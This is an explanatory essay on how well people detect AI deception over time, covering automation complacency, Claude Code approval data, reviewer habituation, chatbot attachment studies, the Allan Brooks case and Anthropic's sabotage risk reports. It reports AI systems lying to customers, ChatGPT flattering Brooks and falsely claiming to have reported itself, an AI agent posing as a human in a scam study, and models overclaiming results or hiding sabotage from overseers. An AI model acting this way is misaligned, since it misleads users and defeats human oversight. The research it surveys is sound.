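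Nobody had instructed the agents to lie. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, agents told about as many lies to trusting customers as to wary ones. But wary customers detected 72% of the lies, while trusting customers detected only 32%. Lies succeeded 18% of the time with wary customers and 58% with trusting ones.

The direction of this result was close to inevitable, because the researchers had programmed trusting customers to check less. They also set the level of trust at the start, so it didn't develop through long use, and it usually fell after the agent lied. The size of the difference still matters because every customer had access to the same policy. A trusting customer could have caught more of the agent's lies by looking up the policy as often as a wary one did, without any special skill at reading the agent.

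## Whether people check AI agents less the longer they use them

After months with an agent that seems to work well, real users might check it as little as the trusting customers in that simulation did. Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to expect this.

People who supervise a reliable machine often stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it happens when other tasks compete with the machine for people's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Complacency differs from truth bias, which affects how a person judges a statement, because it can keep her from looking at the statement at all. She may know that the machine sometimes fails and still not check,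 because checking takes time and almost never reveals a problem.

The programmer's work encourages complacency because she answers messages or starts a second agent on something else while her first agent spends twenty minutes on a task.

### Drivers after a month

To find out whether people check less over time, researchers have to follow the same people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT did this by lending 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controlled speed, distance from the car ahead and lane position, but the driver remained responsible throughout. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) used video to measure how much of the time drivers were busy with a phone, food or anything else that occupied their eyes and hands.

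| Share of driving time spent on something else | First two weeks | Second two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First group, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| First group, driving manually | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Second group, with Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Second group, driving manually | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Third group, with Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |
| Third group, driving manually | 15.2% | 18.7% |

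At first, drivers in two of the groups were more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it. Within a month, their distraction while using it had more than tripled. Distraction during manual driving rose much less in one group and fell in the other, so the drivers hadn't simply become more careless overall.

But these figures come from very little driving. In the second two weeks, the first group used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour on the roads the researchers analysed, and the second group for about 36 minutes. The overall increase in the first group was not statistically significant.

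The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks, several times as much as either of the other groups did all month, so they may have gone through the same change in days. But their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits, and Volvo had updated the software in between. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said he couldn't be sure whether the software explained the differences.

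### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest body of data on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Its study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to confirm each action, such as running a command or editing a file, but they could switch on auto-approve to let it act without asking.

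Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them had full auto-approve on in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent while it was working in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

One reading is that people check less as they gain experience. People who have used the agent longer are more likely to turn on auto-approve, as the research on complacency would predict, and once it is on they no longer see each command before it runs.

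Anthropic favors another explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. New users approve each step, so they can refuse a bad one before it runs and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also suggests that they may have developed better instincts about when to step in.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) gives this second reading some support. In field observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99, it found that developers planned the work before the agent began and checked what it produced. But experience in software is different from long use of one agent, and survey respondents may overstate how much they check.

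The rise in interruptions could come entirely from more people using auto-approve, without anybody becoming more watchful or better at noticing trouble, so it is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Suppose users who approve each step interrupt in 1% of turns, users on auto-approve interrupt in 21%, and these rates never change. If the share of turns on auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21) to 9% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21). The 1% and 21% are invented, but Anthropic's explanation of why new users rarely interrupt implies a difference of this kind.

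### What an interruption can catch

Nobody knows how many of these interruptions caught the agent misleading its user. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The list has no category for deception, so a user who caught a false claim may be counted under "corrections", together with users who were supplying missing context.

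Interruptions also come at the wrong time to catch false work reports, because the agent usually reports at the end of a turn, when there is nothing left to interrupt. To catch a false report, the user has to open the log or run the tests again, neither of which affects the rates of auto-approval or interruption. In these data, a programmer who manually approves every command but believes every summary could therefore look more careful than one who lets the agent run freely but tests everything it delivers.

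The people who reach 750 sessions are also not a random sample of those who start. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 of them always use auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave because they find the constant prompts tiresome, 20 of the 50 people who remain use auto-approve. The rate has risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior.

People who catch an agent lying may also be more likely to stop using it. A larger share of the remaining users would be people whose agent never lied to them, or who never noticed when it did.

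The most experienced users in this analysis were unusually heavy users. The data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Less intervention can also be a reasonable response to better work. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

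### Clicking through permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users read a plan before the work starts, but permission prompts may arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while they are busy with something else.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether users are checking carefully, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment built for the study, and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

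This decline happened within one session, so it shows how quickly people tire of prompts rather than how a year of use affects them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk.

A rough calculation suggests that the testers could partly distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, but had a very high threshold for refusing a command. If they refused about 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, then catching 13.6% of the dangerous ones corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, well above the 0.24 typical of people judging strangers' lies. To catch half of the dangerous commands at the same sensitivity, they would have had to refuse about 22% of the harmless ones, which few people would tolerate. This calculation is only a guide, because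 it applies ordinary users' refusal rate to the testers.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. Auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most plans in August, replaces the prompts with an automated check that blocks risky actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

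Many users had already cut down on permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Now that auto mode is the default, later auto-approval figures will be weaker evidence of how much users have chosen to trust the agent.

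People who approve an agent's actions without looking closely may still review its results carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, perhaps because heavier users hear about more incidents. The programmer could therefore stop reading prompts in her first week and still judge finished work well a year later.

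### Reviewers whose job is to check

On GitHub, where many programmers share and develop code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. These reviewers are overseers rather than users. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months. They compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with that reviewer's later ones, which avoids much of the bias caused by people dropping out.

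The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Agents' later pull requests were no smaller than their earlier ones, so easier tasks probably don't explain the rise.

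Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust, been under pressure from a growing backlog, or fallen into the habit of approving without inspecting. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have approved more but inspected as closely as before.

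That argument seems too strong. Better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line, because there would be less to criticize. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had contributed 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects.

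The median time between a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, more likely because the work sat in a queue than because reviewers read it more closely. Reviewers with a queue have other tasks competing for their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition.

Some developers report checking more over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One participant recalled using AI tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, but another said the tools had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct and secure. The participants whom the researchers could match across both surveys shifted towards verification overall. But an agent that writes more code leaves more to verify, so developers can spend more time checking while giving each change less attention.

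### Whether trust follows experience

If users trusted an agent more simply because time had passed, they would end up trusting bad agents as much as good ones. *When AI Persuades* seems at first to show that this doesn't happen. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions in random order, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other thirty were wrong but came with explanations a language model had written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

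Participants' trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after they detected one attack and nearly 2.0 after they detected ten in a row. Over runs without attacks, trust rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. Fan and colleagues conclude that repeatedly detecting attacks gradually lowers trust and that a run without attacks restores it.

But an attack counted as detected when the participant rated trust at 3 or lower. Someone who has just given ten low ratings in a row will probably give another, whatever the AI system does next. The rising runs appear to have the same flaw. Each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among thirty wrong ones, so the chance of all ten appearing in a row is about 1 in 27 million. Runs of ten "without attacks" must therefore also depend on how people rated the answers, and most of these runs probably included some wrong answers.

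Other results from the experiment avoid this problem and show a much weaker response to experience. Participants trusted an answer almost equally whether the previous one had been right or wrong. Average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). They could hardly learn from wrong answers that they didn't recognise as wrong, much like the people in Jones and colleagues' experiment who got no feedback.

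Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for less frequent users. Surveys of ordinary users can't easily show whether use or trust comes first, because use may build trust, but people who distrust a tool also have little reason to keep using it. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35), while trust did not differ by how familiar students said they were with such models.

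Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four students, and two of them described how their trust had changed. One had begun to rely on ChatGPT for gathering information, but trusted it less after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist. The other checked its answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and came to trust it more, though not for important tasks. Both adjusted their trust in response to what they found by checking, which a user who has stopped checking cannot do.

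### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the programmer has had 750 sessions with her agent and has never noticed a lie. If p is the chance that a session contains a lie she notices, and it is the same in every session, the chance of 750 clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^750. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^750 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/750 = 0.4%

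The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians use this shortcut when something has not happened in a long run of trials.

So she can be fairly confident that she would notice a lie in no more than about one session in 250. But if she notices only one lie in ten, the true rate could be ten times higher, at 4%, or about 30 lies in her 750 sessions. A new colleague who checked 75 sessions thoroughly enough to catch every lie, and found none, would have equally good reason to trust the agent.

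The difference between 0.4% and 4% could easily change what she should do. If checking a report takes five minutes and believing a false one wastes five hours of her time, a thorough check is worthwhile whenever more than one report in 60 (about 1.7%) is false. She would therefore be right to stop checking every report if the rate is 0.4% but wrong if it is 4%, and she can't tell from her record which it is.

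She could plausibly see a clean record even if the agent misreported fairly often. If it falsely claimed to have finished the work in one report out of fifty, about the rate Anthropic found in everyday use, she would receive about 15 false reports in 750 sessions. If she noticed one in ten of them on average, she would still have a 22% chance of noticing none.

The record is even weaker evidence if her checking has declined. Suppose she notices half of any lies in the first 50 sessions, then relaxes and notices one in fifty over the next 700. The first 50 sessions are equivalent to 25 checked perfectly, and the next 700 add only 14 more. Her upper bound on the rate of lying is then about 3/39, or nearly 8%. Had she kept checking as well as she did at first, it would have been 0.8%. Most of her evidence about the agent's honesty comes from the first few weeks, though she probably feels it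 comes from the whole year.

All of this assumes that a lie is equally likely in every session. A system that deceives only when the stakes are high could go through hundreds of routine sessions without lying, and those sessions would reveal nothing about how it behaves in high-stakes ones. If only five of the 750 sessions involved high stakes and she would have noticed any lie in them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of lying in such sessions is 45%. If she notices only one lie in ten, she would have a 59% chance of noticing nothing even if the agent had lied in all five.

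## Whether emotional attachment to a chatbot weakens suspicion

Liking an AI system may lead a user to believe what it tells her, even though liking it gives her no reason to trust it. A long clean record does give her some reason, even if a weaker one than she thinks, but she can come to like the system much faster than it can build such a record.

A chatbot's friendly manner may weaken suspicion even before a user becomes attached to it. The communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they called a new AI health assistant. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got a highly conversational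 reply found the information more credible than those who got a plainer one.

Every participant received false information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to believe claims in general. One exchange is also too short for anyone to become attached to a chatbot.

Some participants could click a button to check whether evidence backed the chatbot's answer, and nearly half did so when it was optional. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. One version of the chatbot made everyone click before going on, but where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more doubtful from the start, so checking may not explain all of the difference in trust.

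### A week of text messages

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months, then steer them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI agent could do the befriending. They had interviewed 145 insiders, many of them forced into the work by traffickers, and found that in one operation 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

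Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, enrolled in what they thought was a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 finished it. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added software that made typing errors, delayed its replies and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but offered friendship rather than romance.

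At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI partner more overall (p = .007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = .004) and felt connection (p = .020). The difference in perceived reliability was less certain (p = .076).

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human partner 18% (roughly ten people and four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but with so few people it is fragile. An exact test for paired answers would give a p-value from about .03 to .18, depending on how many people installed both apps. The partners also recommended different kinds of app: the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

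Participants thought both partners were human, so the experiment shows that an AI agent can win people's trust while posing as a person, but not how they would treat a partner they knew to be an AI.

A few participants briefly wondered whether their AI partner was human, and one asked whether it was using AI to write its answers. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. Asking directly would not have helped either. When Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to three leading models and asked each one questions such as "Are you a bot?" many times, none ever admitted to being an AI.

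When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret small oddities once they know that an AI was present. But participants couldn't have identified the AI by hindsight alone. If all of them had been guessing, 20 or more would have been right in only about one in 16,500 such experiments. They had apparently noticed enough to tell the partners apart, but used what they had noticed only when somebody raised the possibility of an AI, much as Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

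To find out whether fondness for an AI makes people less suspicious of it, researchers would need to make the same AI warm towards some people and cool towards others.

### Attachment over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth in this way in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, but they did not test whether people could detect deception. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and described supposed experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

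The table compares people who talked to the warmer versions with people who talked to the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference with a warmer AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
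| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |

Reliance is the closest of these measures to trust. It covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it had given. Warmth increased reliance, but by less than half as much as it increased sadness at parting, and it had no detectable effect on how helpful people found the AI. If fondness affected every judgment, it should have raised ratings of helpfulness too. This is mildly reassuring, although a person can judge a chatbot's usefulness accurately and still be wrong about its honesty.

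Conversation topic affected people's reliance more than the AI's warmth did. People assigned to personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to political ones, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But the personal-topic group found their conversations less helpful, by 4.3 points. Part of the reliance gap may come from the reliance questions, since someone who discusses her own problems every day has more advice to act on than someone who debates government policy.

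Over the month, people became sadder about conversations ending, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. But they also felt less understood, and this decline was steeper with a warmer AI. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warmer AI produced one additional case for every 23 people who used it. Someone in this group might keep returning to a chatbot without becoming more inclined to believe it.

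Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the AI and fell with the warmest. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Neither warmth nor memory had a detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

Close friends may be better at catching each other's lies because they know more about each other's lives. But a chatbot's stories about its childhood or its weekend are invented, so they give the user no facts to check later claims against, though they may make her feel that she knows it better.

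*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. People who trusted the chatbot more at the end were also more emotionally dependent on it, after allowing for how dependent they had been earlier (regression coefficient 0.13). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They measured trust only once, so the result can't show whether trust led to dependence, dependence led to trust, or something else led to both.

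The trial also found that people who used a voice designed to be emotionally engaging ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they talked (coefficient −0.11). This fits poorly with the idea that warm design creates attachment. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent, but they chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the dependence. Dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

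A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that studies have not shown that people form true attachments to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues' main measure has this problem, because people can also feel sad when a television series ends. The researchers tried to avoid relying only on what people said by letting them say goodbye to the AI after the last session, which took a little time. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and they were twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. But on average, people did not say goodbye more often to the warmer versions than to the colder ones.

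### Allan Brooks

The people in these trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. The New York Times reported his story that year, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the whole exchange of more than a million words.

Brooks already trusted ChatGPT. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he had used it for a few years to write emails, find recipes and work through his feelings after his marriage ended. On 6 May he asked it about the number pi and offered some of his own ideas. ChatGPT praised them, and within days it had convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He named the chatbot Lawrence and, at its urging, wrote to warn the US National Security Agency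 and the Canadian police.

He kept having doubts. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he asked whether it was stuck in a role play, it told him that he had cracked real encryption keys.

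Fifty reassurances may feel like a lot of evidence, but they are worth very little if the chatbot would have given them anyway. Suppose the chance that an untrained person has made such a discovery is one in a thousand. Suppose also that the chatbot always reassures someone who has made one, and reassures someone who hasn't 19 times out of 20. One reassurance then multiplies the odds of a real discovery by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If all fifty were independent, they would multiply the odds by

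(1/0.95)^50 ≈ 13

which would raise the chance to about 1 in 78. But they came from the same chatbot in the course of one long exchange, so together they were probably worth little more than the first.

Brooks also looked for outside opinions. He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic, but his older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT, which explained at length why his brother was wrong. Milton writes that by then Brooks trusted the chatbot more than his brother. Brooks also tried Google's chatbot, Gemini. At first he asked leading questions, and it replied that if his theory worked, his mind was almost unprecedented in history.

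On 24 May he asked Gemini again, this time neutrally and as a hypothetical. It put the chance that such a discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was not real. Gemini therefore helped to end his belief, but only after he reworded the question.

Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had done so and that the company would review the conversation, and when he asked for proof, it described the reports in more detail. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no means of sending such a report. These false claims about its own actions are the clearest deception in the case. Its praise for his mathematics is harder to classify as deception, because a model that goes along with an excited user may hold no information that contradicts him.

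Adler nearly believed the claim himself. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't do what it claimed, but its replies were so emphatic that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. Adler had no attachment to this chatbot, and Brooks had stopped trusting it by then, so attachment can't explain why the claim was so convincing. Adler could check the claim because he could reach someone who knew. Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team, but at first he received only automatic replies.

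### What the case can show

Brooks was misled for weeks even though he repeatedly voiced suspicion. He took most of his doubts to the chatbot itself, much like the participant in Gressel and colleagues' experiment who asked about AI and accepted the answer. Closeness may make this more likely, because people tend to bring their worries to someone they trust.

One case can't show that attachment was the cause. Brooks had left school early and could not judge the mathematics. As far as anyone has reported, his four friends had no bond with Lawrence, but the ideas impressed them too. His brother had no obvious advantage in mathematics, but he could see how Brooks was behaving.

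Two years of ordinary use may also have misled Brooks about what to expect, because ChatGPT had changed since he came to trust it. OpenAI improved its memory of users' earlier conversations in April 2025, and withdrew an especially flattering update to the same model shortly before his conversation about pi.

Flattery alone might have been enough to weaken Brooks's suspicion. Adler ran OpenAI's detection tools on a conversation in which ChatGPT had sent Brooks more than 200 messages. The tools flagged 86% of the messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling him how exceptional he was. To separate the effects of attachment and flattery, researchers would have to give the same praise to people who felt no attachment to the chatbot, which would be hard to justify ethically.

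Nobody knows how common such cases are. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases by October 2025. By January 2026, a support group that Brooks helps run had more than 200 members, including relatives of people affected, but people who still believe their chatbot have no reason to join. Paech, Klyman and colleagues (2026) describe the reports as anecdotal and say it is still unclear how users and chatbots interact during these long delusional "spirals". OpenAI says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

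### What a user has to lose

Motivated inaccuracy, or failing to see a truth that would hurt, seems at first to require a relationship that the truth could damage. A chatbot doesn't leave or stop speaking to a user who accuses it of lying. When Brooks finally accused ChatGPT of lying, it told him he had been right to challenge it. If ten Brinke and colleagues are correct that people detect lies better when they worry less about the consequences of an accusation, users should find it easier to suspect a chatbot than a friend. Brooks's many questions suggest he was not afraid to ask.

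But he had other things to lose. By the third week he had written to government agencies under his own name, described himself on LinkedIn as a cryptography researcher, neglected his work and told a friend that he expected to become rich. If the theory was false, he would have to give up the discovery and accept that he had embarrassed himself, and he feared it would also mean he had lost his mind. Milton reports that when dozens of researchers ignored his messages, he thought, "This theory has to be real. It has to be."

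According to Ickes and Simpson, people avoid a painful truth only while the signs are ambiguous. Silence from researchers is ambiguous because they may be busy or may not have read the message. Gemini's second answer was unambiguous, and Brooks gave up his belief the same day. This fits the pattern, although motivated inaccuracy wouldn't predict that he would keep looking for a test.

His stake in the theory had grown each time he acted on ChatGPT's word. A user can therefore have more reason over time not to want to know the truth, even if she doesn't grow fonder of the chatbot. Joe Alary, another member of the support group, spent five months building an AI companion and more than $25,000 on equipment. The companion had persuaded him he was close to a grand theory of physics, and he still believed this after a stay in a psychiatric ward. He stopped believing it when programmers he had hired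 opened his files and found only meaningless fragments of code.

Some users do feel they have a relationship to lose. When OpenAI was about to replace GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, members of an online group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals. They were mourning a companion, though, and had not caught it in a lie. A wife who discovers her husband's affair may have to end the marriage, but someone who catches a chatbot in a false statement can keep talking to it. Even a devoted user would therefore have little reason to ignore most false statements.

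A programmer who likes her AI model may have more reason to worry that attachment weakens her suspicion when the model's statement is about her, or about what it supposedly feels for her. Human couples also seem to detect deception worst in such cases, as when Anderson's participants judged whether their partner found someone else attractive. Researchers could test this by having warm and cold versions of a chatbot tell users several falsehoods, only some of them flattering, and seeing which ones people checked. If the comparison with couples holds, the programmer's liking for the model would matter little when it reports that the tests passed, but more when it tells her that her design is brilliant.

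## Whether the developer's own staff notice when a model deceives

People who work for a model's developer seem better placed than the programmer to notice when it deceives them. They use it before anyone else, they remember how earlier models behaved, and some of them can read records that customers never see. Developers rely on this when they argue that a model is safe. Anthropic has published several versions of the argument, and its confidence in some parts has changed.

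### What Anthropic expects its staff to notice

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, by which they mean the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research or planting flaws in code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Sabotage usually involves deception, because it works best when people believe the model is doing the job they gave it.

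Anthropic (2025) argued in part that its employees use the models all day and report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button or internal chat channels. It expected this ordinary use to be "one of the main ways" staff would detect an attempt at sabotage. It thought they would be most likely to notice one in a model's first few days inside the company, when people use it more cautiously and are especially inclined to report problems.

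So staff are most watchful when a model is new to them. Familiarity may still help them, since someone who has used the previous model for months can notice what has changed. But the argument gives no reason to think that staff get better at catching a model's deception the longer they use it. They apparently report less over time, either because they relax or because the model has stopped surprising them.

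Anthropic also listed developments that would weaken its case, including the use of a new model for sensitive work where fewer than 25 technical staff could see much of what the model did. Having more observers helps if they notice different things. If each of 25 employees had an independent 5% chance of noticing a problem (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. But if they tend to miss the same things, 25 employees may do little better than one. A false claim that sounds right to one engineer will often sound right to colleagues with the same training.

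Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, repeats most of the passage on informal observation. It still says that staff are especially inclined to report issues in the first few days with a new model, but no longer says that they use the model more cautiously then, or that ordinary use is one of the main ways of detecting sabotage.

That may be only a change of wording, but the same report gives a reason to expect staff to notice less. Anthropic's employees usually have to approve a command from its coding agent unless that kind of command is already on their allowed list. Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is probably because such reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, "leading to a low level of user caution". Its staff therefore seem to tire of permission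 prompts much as its customers do, who also approve fewer actions step by step as they gain experience.

Anthropic writes in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that employees "do not blindly trust" the model's work, because they know the mistakes it commonly makes. These include writing insecure code, overclaiming research results and making errors that can leave a safety measure looking less promising than it is. This familiarity gives staff a reason to review the model's work and doubt its claims.

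Familiarity's most plausible benefit is probably that it makes staff more likely to check the model's work. An employee who has caught the model overclaiming can trust its next report less and look at the results herself, even if she sees no signs of deception in the report. But she also decides where to look based on the mistakes she knows about, so she might miss a new kind of deception elsewhere. Anthropic gives no figures for how often its staff review the model's work or how much they miss.

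Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed showed little caution about commands but had a healthy distrust of results.

Employees who tried Mythos Preview early noticed that it sometimes ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past an obstacle, and their reports were among the ways Anthropic found out. But the model usually did this openly. The episode shows that staff report visible misbehaviour, which is easier to notice than a false account.

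Someone also has to act on what staff report. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign people to major problems than to rare ones with no clear path to disaster. As of February, it had not tested how well its investigations would catch a misaligned model, meaning one that behaves in ways its developer would clearly object to. It expected them to catch blatant cases, but perhaps not subtle ones without a "smoking gun".

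### Judging a model by its predecessors

Anthropic's staff also know its older models, and in 2025 the company used that experience as evidence that Claude Opus 4 was probably not deceiving its testers. People inside and outside the company had used Claude Sonnet 3.7 widely for months. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, somebody should have noticed by then, because users would complain about serious incidents even where Anthropic wasn't watching. Nobody had noticed such a difference, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4 in a similar way.

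The weak point of this argument is that users complain only about what they notice. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for models that are better at deceiving people, and newer models are generally more capable. Anthropic accepted part of this in April 2026, when it gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the capability gap between that model and its predecessor was larger than in previous releases. It also conceded that a model might in principle behave well for many months after release because it couldn't risk getting caught, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or any less capable model.

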